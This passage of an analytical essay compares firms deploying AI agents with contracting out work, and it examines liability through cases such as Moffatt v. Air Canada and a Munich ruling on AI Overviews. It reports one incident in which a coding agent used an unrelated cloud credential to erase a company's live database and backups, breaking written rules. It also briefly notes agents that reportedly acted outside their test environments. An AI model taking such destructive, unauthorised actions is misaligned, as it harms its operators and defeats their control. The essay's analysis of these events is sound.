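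Workplaces covered by the law reduced their use of contract workers, by 18.1% according to the abstract of Ha's paper and 14% according to its introduction. They did not hire employees to replace them, but existing employees worked longer hours. Injuries fell by 0.46 per 10,000 workers overall and by 0.54 per 10,000 among contract workers. The companies also invested more in safety and put 12% fewer workers in risky facilities. If they had used contract workers only for lower wages and flexibility, the new law would have given them little reason to use fewer.

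The safety result depends on very few accidents. Ha's data include 122 workplaces above the threshold, with up to 650 people each. If the injury rates are annual, a fall of 0.46 per 10,000 comes to three or four injuries a year across all 122 workplaces. Ha also estimates that the law reduced the companies' market value by 25 percentage points, which seems far too much for a safety rule and suggests that the two groups differed in other ways. The study also can't separate the effect of liability from that of publicity, because the Korean safety agency began issuing press releases about injured contract workers.

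Contracting out can also go well. After an explosion at a Phillips 66 chemical complex in Texas killed 23 people in October 1989, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, paid for a study of the petrochemical industry. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Improved Contractor Safety Training Urged*, the study recommended that the government require plant managers to take responsibility for safety.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Contradictions Seen in OSHA's Safety Study* (1990) describes a plant that had the lowest injury rates in the group OSHA studied, both for its employees and for its main contract workers. The plant treated its contract workers much like employees. It trained them and often supervised them, and nearly 90% had worked there since its construction. Contractors had to meet strict safety requirements before they could bid, and they paid their workers about as much as the plant paid its own.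 One plant can't prove much, but its record suggests that how a firm manages outside workers matters more for safety than who employs them.

Specialist contractors may be safer than a firm's own staff at jobs the firm rarely does. For this reason, Jackson and Quinlan, who want mines to use fewer contractors, make an exception for major shutdowns and repairs. Litwin and colleagues accept that well-run outsourcing might not spread infections, but they doubt that many hospitals pay for it, because most outsource to save money. Based on the evidence, contracting out probably causes some harm when a firm mainly wants to cut costs or avoid responsibility, but how much is far less certain.

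### Four mechanisms and what they predict for AI agents

The research suggests four ways contracting out can cause harm or shift it to someone else. Each leads to a testable prediction about AI agents.

Firms can pass risky work on to others. Conner and colleagues suggest that contractors near the top of the chain may keep the safer jobs, although their data can't exclude other explanations, such as poor coordination among many companies on one site. A firm that adopts an AI agent also chooses which work to hand over, and it has the most reason to worry about mistakes that cost it money. The travel company loses money if the refund agent approves a claim it should have refused, but if the agent refuses a valid claim, the customer doesn't get the refund unless they contest the decision.

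Firms will therefore probably let agents act alone where mistakes mostly hurt outsiders, and keep people involved where mistakes hurt the firm. The travel company's clerks would check large payments but not large refusals. Researchers could test this by comparing how often people review each type of decision when the sums and error rates are similar. The prediction is wrong if firms review refusals as closely as payments.

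Passing on the risky work also makes error rates hard to compare. The travel company's call center gets the cases the AI agent can't settle, so its staff may make more mistakes than the agent even if they are better at the job. For a fair comparison, both would have to handle the same cases.

Firms can also avoid involvement with contractors' workers to limit their own liability. The petrochemical plants in Rebitzer's research left safety training to the contractors for this reason, and the Upjohn Institute adds that the contractors' training was worse than the plants' own. Because the plants had more money than the contractors, lawyers for people injured in accidents often tried to prove that the plant was the real employer. This gave managers another reason to stay away from the contractors' workers.

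A firm might similarly avoid testing an AI agent, reviewing its decisions or keeping a list of its known faults if doing so could make the firm liable. If so, firms will test and review their agents less where liability depends on what they control or know, and more where they have to pay for the agent's mistakes regardless. After a change in the law like Korea's, researchers could test this prediction well by comparing spending on testing and review at firms just inside and just outside the new rule. The prediction matters only if the law lets firms avoid liability for an agent, and whether it does is less settled for software than for contractors.

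Communication can break down between the people who notice a problem and those who can fix it. The Upjohn Institute describes contract workers who did not know whether to report an accident to the plant's supervisor or to their own employer. *Temporary Workers*, from the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, warns that when two companies share responsibility for safety, neither may take full responsibility. Jackson and Quinlan list a communication gap between subcontractors and other workers among the failures behind the 2005 Texas City refinery fire.

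With an AI agent, customers and the remaining clerks are likely to notice mistakes first, but only the vendor may be able to correct some of them. Suppose a fault causes ten wrong refusals a day, each costing $300. If the company can fix it in two days, the loss is $6,000. If the complaint has to pass through the call center, the company's software team and the vendor's support desk, and the fix takes 30 days, the loss is $90,000. Faults are therefore likely to last longer when another company has to fix them. Researchers could test this by comparing the time from first complaint to correction for agents that firms built themselves and agents they licensed.

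Suppliers can cut quality where the buyer has trouble measuring it, which Elkomy and colleagues call "quality shading." A cleaning company on a fixed fee keeps whatever it doesn't spend, and a hospital manager can see whether a floor looks clean but not whether it has spores on it. An AI vendor on a fixed fee could likewise save money by using a cheaper model or running fewer checks on each case. If the travel company instead pays for each case the agent closes, the vendor earns as much from a wrong refusal as from a correct one.

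The agent should therefore do well on what the contract measures, such as response times and cases closed, and worse on what the contract leaves out, such as whether refusals were correct. The gap should be widest where customers can't tell that the agent made a mistake. An outside auditor could check a random sample of decisions and compare the results with the figures in the vendor's reports. If the two rise and fall together, quality shading is not a serious problem.

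### How far the comparison holds

Licensing an AI agent most resembles contracting out in the relationship between buyer and supplier. A travel company that licenses an agent, like a hospital that hires a cleaning company, buys work it can't fully inspect from a supplier that probably knows more about the work's weaknesses. The vendor may also have built its agent on another company's AI model, which creates a chain of suppliers like the chain of subcontractors on a building site. The comparison between the agent itself and a worker is weaker.

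Most of the evidence on contracting out concerns injuries, which software can't suffer, and handing a dangerous job to a machine can remove the risk to workers altogether. But human workers also have their own reasons to be careful. A roofer wants to avoid a fall whatever the contract says, and a hospital cleaner may care about the patients or want to keep the job. An AI agent has no body to protect and owns nothing it could lose. The hospital studies are therefore a better guide to agents than the injury studies, but neither can predict how many mistakes an agent will make.

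Several causes of contractors' accidents have no close counterpart in software. Agents don't get tired or rush to finish a shift, and they have no wages for a supplier to cut. They also don't hide mistakes for fear of losing their jobs, the way some temps hide injuries. But an experienced clerk who sees the same strange refusal five times in a morning may well ask a manager about it. An agent might repeat the refusal all day unless its designers gave it a way to notice the pattern and report it.

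An AI agent can also repeat one fault in every case it handles. Suppose 4,000 refund claims a year depend on a rule about missed connections, and anyone who misreads the rule wrongly refuses every such claim they handle. If 20 clerks handle 200 claims each, and each clerk has a 5% chance of misreading the rule, they will wrongly refuse an average of 200 claims a year, at a cost of $60,000. An agent that handles all the claims with the same 5% chance of error also averages 200 wrong refusals a year, but it makes none in 19 years out of 20 and 4,000 in the other, at a cost of $1.2 million.

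This makes the judgment-proof problem worse even though the average number of mistakes is the same. A supplier with $300,000 in assets could almost always pay for the clerks' mistakes, because the losses would exceed that amount only if more than five clerks misread the rule in the same year. The same supplier could pay only a quarter of the cost of the agent's bad year. A firm that tries an agent for a year and finds no wrong refusals of this kind has learned little about the risk.

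But a fault that affects every case is easier to find and correct. If the company checked ten missed-connection claims during the agent's bad year, all ten would be wrong. If one clerk had misread the rule instead, the company would miss the problem in about 60% of such checks. The company can then fix all the agent's later cases with a single correction, whereas it would have to find and retrain each clerk who misread the rule.

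The deploying firm may also control an agent more closely than it could control a contractor's staff. It can often write the agent's instructions, cap how much money the agent can pay out, and change either within minutes. When the fault is in those settings, the firm doesn't have to wait for another company to fix it, so the prediction about slow corrections should not apply. This control helps less when the fault is in the underlying model, which the firm usually can't change, or when the agent doesn't follow its instructions.

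Finally, the firm or vendor can record everything an agent does, including each document it opens and each payment it makes or refuses. Cleaners leave no record of which bed rails they missed, and researchers who studied mines had trouble finding out even how many hours contractors worked. Complete logs should make it harder for a vendor to cut quality unnoticed, if someone reads them.

A log records what the agent did, but not whether it was right. To find out how many refusals were wrong, the travel company would have to compare them with the customers' tickets and its own refund policy. At five minutes a case, checking 1% of the desk's 200,000 annual decisions would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one clerk's time. Most companies could easily afford that, but one trying to avoid responsibility for the agent's decisions may prefer not to have a record of how many were wrong.

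## Whether a firm answers for its AI agent

An employer has to pay for a clerk's mistake if the clerk did something wrong on the job. An AI agent can make the same mistake, but the law has no way to call software careless. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that current law treats AI agents as tools, much like older computer programs. Calling them "agents" doesn't change this, because a legal agent is someone who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the leading American definition, which requires the agent's consent, and software can't consent.

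A customer who sues over an AI agent's mistake may have to prove that the company itself was careless, which a customer harmed by a careless clerk doesn't have to do. If the claim fails, the customer bears the loss. Herbosch calls this rule the most basic in liability and says people often overlook it.

### One wrong promise in three cases

A traveler has a $700 ticket and needs to stay home with a sick parent. The travel company refunds tickets in such cases, but only if the customer applies before canceling. The traveler asks whether she can cancel now and apply next week, and is told she can. She cancels, and the company refuses the refund. If she had been given the right answer, she would have applied first and got her $700 back.

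If a clerk gave the answer, the traveler has to prove that the clerk said it, that a careful clerk would not have, and that she lost money by reasonably relying on it. The company then pays because the clerk was at work, even if it hired and trained the clerk well. The traveler may also have a contract claim. Because the company gave the clerk the job of telling customers what they could have, the promise may bind the company even if the clerk's mistake was understandable.

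If a worker at the outside call center gave the answer, the same proof makes the call center liable as the worker's employer. To collect from the travel company, she needs an exception to the contractor rule. Her best chance is apparent authority, because the company sent her to that number through its website. Otherwise she has to show either that the company chose the call center carelessly or that it kept control of the part that went wrong, perhaps by writing the script.

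If an AI agent gave the customer a wrong answer, she can't rely on a clerk's carelessness in giving it. She has to persuade a court that the answer was the company's own statement, or that the agent should count as the company's representative. If she sues over a careless misstatement, she also has to show that someone was careless in choosing, setting up, testing or monitoring the agent. The evidence about what those people did is in the company's files. If they did their jobs well and the agent still got it wrong, she can lose a claim that she would have won if a clerk had carelessly given the same answer.

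### The agent's words as the firm's own

The simplest solution is to treat whatever the agent writes as the company's own words. The company chose to use the agent to communicate with customers, and customers can't know which of its messages to believe. A court that takes this approach doesn't need to decide whether software can be anyone's employee or representative.

The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares the same day. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, flew, and applied within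 the 90 days. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay the difference.

The tribunal found that this met the requirements for negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. It called the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website" and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

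According to the ruling, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission." Many accounts of the case attribute the separate-entity argument to the airline itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, quotes a BBC report that attributes Rivers's phrase to the airline. The airline's actual argument was broader and weaker, because it would have excused the company for a human clerk's advice too. The case is therefore little guide to how a court would answer a serious argument that an AI system acted on its own.

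The decision gives even less guidance on how careful a company has to be. Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care, but the airline had given him no information about what kind of chatbot it was. He could rely only on the wrong answer, the page that contradicted it, and the airline's failure to explain why customers should trust one over the other. If a wrong answer is enough to prove carelessness, the company is in effect strictly liable. If a company presented a year of test results, a court would have to decide how much testing is enough.

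Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analyzed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the ruling as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. It may not go even that far, since it does not rule out that the chatbot was itself a pre-programmed tool.

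A German court has since reached a similar result and explained its reasoning much more fully. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results (LG München I, 2026). Someone had searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, a search that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview answered "yes" and associated the publisher with subscription traps and with dubious companies it had no connection to. None of the pages the overview cited made that association.

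Google argued that an AI overview only summarizes other people's pages, so Google should have to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation, the rule German courts apply to search results. The court disagreed because the overview had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It attributed the statements to Google because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence how it worked.

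Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement doesn't become harmless because a reader could check it, and that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The same reply would work against a travel company that posted a notice under its refund agent saying answers may be wrong.

The judges also considered who else the publisher could have sued. The owners of the linked pages had never made the false claims, so if Google had to remove only obvious violations, a company harmed by a less obvious falsehood would have no one to hold responsible. The court gave this as a reason for rejecting Google's rule.

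The ruling is only an interim order that Google stop making most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and it awards no damages. Under German law, the publisher didn't have to prove fault to get this order, but it generally would have to for damages. The court also noted that Google might be required to check an overview only after a complaint, but it didn't have to decide this because the publisher had complained on February 2 and a search eight days later still produced a similar text. Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reports that Google intends to appeal. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) discusses the ruling alongside another recent German decision as part of an emerging debate. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) treats the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory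 of liability as unusual.

The main difficulty in applying the ruling to the refund desk is that Google both builds and deploys its AI. The travel company also introduced its agent and offers it to customers, but the vendor controls much of how it works. A court would still hold the travel company responsible if it cared mostly about who offered the AI to the public, but might hold the vendor responsible if it cared mostly about who can influence the algorithm. The first approach seems more likely for a reply that appears under the travel company's name, because the customer may not know that a vendor exists.

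Treating the agent's output as the company's own works well for statements because a court can find a statement false without knowing how the software produced it. It works less well for actions. If the agent cancels a hotel booking by mistake, the company is treated as having cancelled it, but a hotel that has no contract with the company may still have to prove that the company did something wrong.

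### Agency law and "employed algorithms"

Apparent authority may help the traveler enforce the refund promise, even though software can't consent to represent anyone, because the doctrine depends mainly on what the company led her to believe. A court would have to apply it to software, but the facts are close to those of the call center because the company sent her to the agent and let it answer questions about refunds. She wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

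Her belief has to be reasonable. A customer who coaxes the agent into promising a free trip around the world can't expect a court to enforce the promise. And the hotel can't rely on apparent authority if it neither dealt with the agent nor relied on anything the agent wrote.

Authority is also harder to define for an agent that plans its own work. Kolt borrows an example in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which sites the agent may use, whether it may hand tasks to other agents, or when it must ask permission. Common sense and some fear of being fired would guide an employee on these points. Kolt thinks agency law is useful for identifying these problems but doubts that its usual remedies will solve them. Rewards and penalties may not work on software, and people may struggle to monitor agents that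 act very quickly and on a very large scale, and whose decisions they can't interpret.

In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) proposes extending employer liability to algorithms. An algorithm would count as a company's employee, for liability purposes only, if the company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, just as it would be for a human employee. Courts would not have to decide that software is a person.

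The refund agent would probably qualify, because the travel company writes the agent's instructions, limits its payouts, can switch it off, and saves on clerks' wages by using it. If it did qualify, the traveler could compare the agent's answer with what a careful clerk would have said, without knowing anything about the company's testing.

Diamantis argues that existing rules apply awkwardly to software and that some companies are already automating work quickly to limit their liability. That motive is hard to separate from the desire to save money, since software is often cheaper than staff. But the incentive exists whether or not managers think about it, because under current rules a company may avoid damages for a mistake if software, rather than an employee, makes it.

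Herbosch rejects employer liability for AI agents for much the same reasons as legal personhood for AI systems. An AI system with legal personhood would need its own property to pay damages and a human to represent it. Diamantis's proposal avoids both problems because the company pays. Herbosch's more general point is harder to answer. If an AI agent is a tool, courts already have rules for people who use tools carelessly, and adding a fictional employee may only complicate those rules.

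The control half of the test is a more practical worry. A travel company could license a sealed agent whose settings it can't change and argue that the vendor controls it, much as some petrochemical plants left safety training to their contractors. It would be harder for the company to deny that it benefits from the agent. But the vendor also benefits from the agent and controls much of it, so a court might have to decide whether the agent has one employer or two.

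Comparing the agent with a human employee also fails when the agent does something no employee could do. A court can ask what a careful clerk would have told the traveler, but it is less clear how a careful clerk would have handled 4,000 cases in an afternoon.

### Carelessness and strict liability

If the traveler has to prove that the travel company was careless, she could try to show that it picked an agent without asking how often it was wrong, gave it an outdated refund policy, skipped testing, or ignored earlier complaints. Ignored complaints are probably the easiest to prove. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee told Moffatt that the airline had noted the chatbot's mistake so it could update the chatbot. A customer who got the same wrong answer a month later would have had a much stronger case than Moffatt did.

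Herbosch points out that when nobody can follow how an agent reached its answer, people can only check the answer by some other method. A doctor can check an AI system's diagnosis against their own training, but many users have no such expertise. This is a fairly small problem for the refund desk, because the company wrote the refund policy and any trained clerk can check an answer against it. It would be a much larger problem for an agent that decides who is likely to repay a loan.

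Requiring proof of carelessness could also encourage companies not to keep records, as the earlier evidence on contractors suggests. A court can counter this by holding missing evidence against the company. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal inferred that the evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. If courts did the same with missing test results, keeping no records would become a risk for the company.

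Even when a negligence rule works perfectly, customers bear some losses because, as Herbosch explains, a company that has been careful enough does not have to pay for the harm it still causes. The rule may also do too little to discourage a company from using a risky method too often. This matters more when the company would have to pay for its clerks' careless mistakes.

Suppose clerks cost the company $400,000 a year, and their careless promises cause $60,000 of losses. An AI agent would cost $300,000 to run and cause $300,000 of losses. A $50,000 program of tests and checks, which is all a court would expect of a reasonable company, would cut those losses to $150,000. Assume that customers with valid claims always collect in full.

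| | Clerks | Agent, company pays only if careless | Agent, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of doing the work | $400,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Tests and checks | – | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Damages the company pays | $60,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Company's total cost | $460,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 |
| Losses customers bear | $0 | $150,000 | $0 |
| Total for everyone | $460,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

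The company buys the tests under either rule, because skipping them would leave it with $300,000 of damages. If it pays only for carelessness, it saves $110,000 a year by switching to the agent, though the switch leaves the company and its customers $40,000 worse off combined. Under strict liability, it keeps the clerks. If the agent cost only $200,000 to run, the company would switch under either rule, and the total would fall to $400,000. Diamantis's proposal would have the same effect as strict liability here if a careful clerk would have avoided all of the agent's remaining mistakes.

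Strict liability also has drawbacks. Herbosch notes that it gives people who might be harmed no reason to be careful, and harm from AI agents often depends on what several parties do. A customer who has read the correct policy but follows the agent's more generous answer is partly responsible for the loss. An agent may also benefit people other than the company that pays for its mistakes. If customers like getting answers at three in the morning but the company can't charge for them, strict liability could make it withdraw an agent that was worth having.

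Herbosch concludes that AI agents resemble ordinary products closely enough for existing law to work with some adjustments, and that the hard cases are very complex systems and those whose benefits go largely to others. That is a reasonable argument against rewriting all of liability law, but the difference in the table remains because existing law applies one rule to clerks and another to software.

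### AB 316 and the FTC chairman

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously. People wrongly remember Air Canada making this argument. The law applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system, so it covers the travel company as well as the vendor.

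The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used the argument successfully. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet opposed the bill in mid-2025, fearing that courts would read it as banning any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault. The final law expressly allows evidence on all three.

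Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). But the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that it wouldn't make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

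The supporters' modest description of the law seems right. If the traveler sued in California, the company couldn't argue that it owed her nothing because the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that it tested the agent properly and that no reasonable company would have foreseen the answer, and it could also blame the vendor. A competent lawyer would probably have chosen those arguments anyway, so the law is more useful for keeping a bad defense from catching on than for changing who wins.

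Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, took a similar position at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson called AI agents tools and criticized describing them as if they were people, which he sees as an attempt to shield companies from liability. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He doesn't want new laws until existing ones prove insufficient. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, and the investigation reportedly covers agents that acted outside their test environments.

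Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, stresses that Ferguson's remarks are not law, and that his past positions were narrower than those remarks may suggest. As an FTC commissioner in 2024, he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a company isn't liable merely because customers could misuse its product. The same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. The travel company's position is closer to DoNotPay's, since the wrong promise would come from the company itself.

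A draft FTC policy complicates this. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) describes the July proposal, which mainly concerns AI companies slanting their systems' answers for political reasons. By contrast, the proposal attributes "hallucinations", false statements that an AI system makes up, to technical and resource limits. It says they don't by themselves raise concerns under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices.

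The two positions are compatible, because a company can be responsible for what its agent says even if an honest mistake by the agent isn't a deceptive practice. But under the draft, the traveler could get little help from the FTC unless the company knew about the mistake and did nothing, or had advertised the agent as more reliable than it was. She can't sue under the FTC Act herself, because only the FTC can enforce it.

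### Acts nobody foresaw

A false refund promise is a fairly easy case because anyone can compare it with the company's policy. Existing law gives much less guidance on an agent that does something its owner never imagined.

Brinsa describes an example from April 2026 involving PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in the company's test area ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found a credential for PocketOS's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the company's live database and the backups stored nearby. The deletion took about nine seconds, and no one had to confirm it.

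Ferguson said in September that when AI companies claim a system escaped human control, the logs later show it doing what it had been told. The PocketOS case doesn't fit that description, because the agent broke explicit written safety rules. But the agent never went beyond the access it had. PocketOS had left a powerful credential where the agent could find it, and the cloud platform didn't require a second approval.

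If a car rental business sued PocketOS for its losses, much would depend on how broadly the court described the event. It was quite predictable that an agent able to delete important data might one day do so by mistake, but hardly anyone could have predicted that this one would respond to a login problem by searching an unrelated file for a credential and deleting a database. Herbosch favors something like the broader description, arguing that the general type of output from today's AI systems is usually foreseeable even if the particular output isn't. On that view, PocketOS could be careless for leaving the credential within the agent's reach, even though nobody expected the agent to use it that way.

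The broader description can go too far, because almost any accident is foreseeable if a court describes it vaguely enough. If "software sometimes does the wrong thing" were sufficient, every company that uses an agent would be liable for any harm the agent caused. A workable test is whether the company could cheaply have limited the damage without knowing how the mistake would happen. The travel company could require a person's approval for more than ten cancellations an hour without predicting why its agent might cancel 300 hotel bookings. Publicity about incidents like PocketOS's will also make it harder for companies to claim they were surprised.

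Some wrongs require intent, not just carelessness. The main US hacking law, for example, requires intentional access. If a clerk broke into a rival's booking system to copy its fares, the rival could point to the clerk's intent. But if an AI agent broke in while looking for cheap hotels, the rival might be unable to find anyone who meant to do it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised this problem at a Senate hearing in the fall of 2026, according to Zweifel-Keegan. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar warning from Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston. Weil thinks an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, yet current law might hold nobody responsible.

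The rival might still sue the travel company for carelessness, but it would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care and could have foreseen the break-in. In Congress, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make AI developers liable if they don't put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. As Stanciuc describes them, both proposals concern AI developers, so they don't settle what a company that only licensed the agent would owe.

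## What harmed customers recover in practice

Even if the law makes the travel company liable for its agent's mistakes, the company will usually pay only the customers who ask. Suppose each of the refund desk's 2,000 yearly mistakes costs a customer $300, for a total of $600,000. If 5% of those customers file claims and every claim succeeds, the company pays 100 people a total of $30,000. The other 1,900 customers bear the remaining $570,000.

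With so few claims, even strict liability gives the company little reason to be careful. The second check would cost $120,000 and prevent half of the mistakes, but it would save the company only $15,000 in payments. It would pay for itself only if more than 40% of harmed customers filed claims.

The earlier comparison, in which strict liability led the company to keep its clerks, assumed that every customer with a valid claim collected in full. If only 5% did, the clerks would cost the company $403,000 a year, while the agent without the testing program would cost $315,000. The company would switch to the agent and skip the tests, even though the company and its customers together would be $140,000 worse off.

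Customers who feel cheated may book elsewhere next time, which gives the company another reason to avoid mistakes, but only those that customers notice.

### Noticing and complaining

If an AI agent wrongly refuses a traveler a refund, she may not know the refusal is wrong unless she compares her ticket with the company's refund policy. If it pays her $40 too little, she may never check. Webber and Newkirk (2026), in *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers*, point out that AI errors are often hard to detect without independent verification.

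A harmed customer also has to know that she can challenge the decision. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organization KFF, cites a KFF survey about appeals against health insurers. Only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

Data on how many people complain is unusually good for health insurance because federal rules require many insurers to report it. In 2024, insurers selling plans through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied about 85 million claims for care from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, or about 0.3%, and the insurers upheld their decision in 66% of the appeals. About 4% of the customers who lost then went to an outside reviewer.

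Most of the 85 million denials may well have been correct. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information. The share of wrongly denied customers who appealed could therefore be much higher than 0.3%. But customers won only about 90,000 appeals. If just 2% of the denials (about 1.7 million) were wrong, those appeals would have corrected about 5% of the mistakes. With a higher error rate, the share would be lower. Some customers got their money another way, because insurers later paid for some of the denied care under a new claim.

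People appeal more often when they are still waiting for treatment. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, and they often require approval before treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), these insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

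Insurers reversed 80.7% of the denials that patients appealed, or about 380,000. KFF cautions that a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked the right documents. Patients with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so the 80.7% rate can't be applied to the 3.6 million denials that nobody challenged. But if insurers would have reversed even one in five of those, patients missed out on about 730,000 reversals, nearly twice as many as they won.

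None of these figures separates decisions made by people from those made with AI. Complaining to a travel company may also be easier than appealing to an insurer. Still, if only about one in nine denials leads to an appeal when a patient may need a hospital or nursing-home stay, 5% does not seem too low for a $300 loss.

How a company handles complaints also affects who gets paid. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed Medicare Advantage denials in 2025, compared with 43% in the HealthCare.gov marketplace. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this may encourage insurers to review the first appeal more carefully.

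If the travel company sends a complaint back to the refund agent that misread the policy, the agent will probably refuse again. A clerk who can overrule the agent is more likely to catch the mistake. Even then, the traveler may get her refund but not the additional $300 the mistake cost her. The company would count the complaint as resolved without having paid any of that $300.

### Proving what the software did

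A customer who sues may have to prove that the software caused her loss, using evidence that the company holds. Lawsuits over health insurers' use of algorithms show how slow this can be. The programs in those lawsuits may only have advised staff, unlike AI agents that act alone, so the parties also dispute whether the software made the decision.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the lawsuit that followed in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer cut off care using a program called nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others.

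The complaint alleges that patients who appealed got about 90% of these denials reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. As Potter explains, the 90% figure covers only the denials that patients challenged, and it remains an allegation. Social media posts have presented it as a "90% error rate" for the software.

UnitedHealth disputes the central claim. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its Optum division says that the lawsuit "has no merit" and that the tool does not make coverage decisions but only helps staff tell families and caregivers what care a patient may need.

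No court has decided whether UnitedHealth or the patients are right. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the breach of contract claims to continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, so the patients can try to show that software decided them instead.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment. The company does not have to hand over the program's data, rules or source code, which the court did not consider relevant to the contract claims. The patients may therefore learn what the insurer wanted the program to do but be unable to test why it gave a particular patient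 a certain number of days.

The order also cites a US Senate staff report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after 2019, when the insurer began using naviHealth's services and its nH Predict software. That fits the patients' account, but because UnitedHealth adopted both together, the increase alone can't show that the software caused it.

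The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to let them represent other patients. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, four years after it began.

Two other large insurers face similar lawsuits. According to Potter, Humana also used nH Predict. In a *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), a federal judge in Kentucky dismissed some of the claims against Humana and let others proceed. The surviving claims mostly concern whether the insurance contract allowed the use of AI in reviewing insurance claims, rather than whether Humana owed particular benefits, as Mealey's *Judge: Humana Must Face Some Claims In AI Benefits Processing Case* (2025) explains.

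The plaintiffs in a July 2023 lawsuit against Cigna allege that its PxDx software rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual review that California law requires. Hilton reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge ruled partly for Cigna but let the plaintiffs revise their complaint. More than three years into the case, the parties were still gathering evidence. Their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) states that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents.

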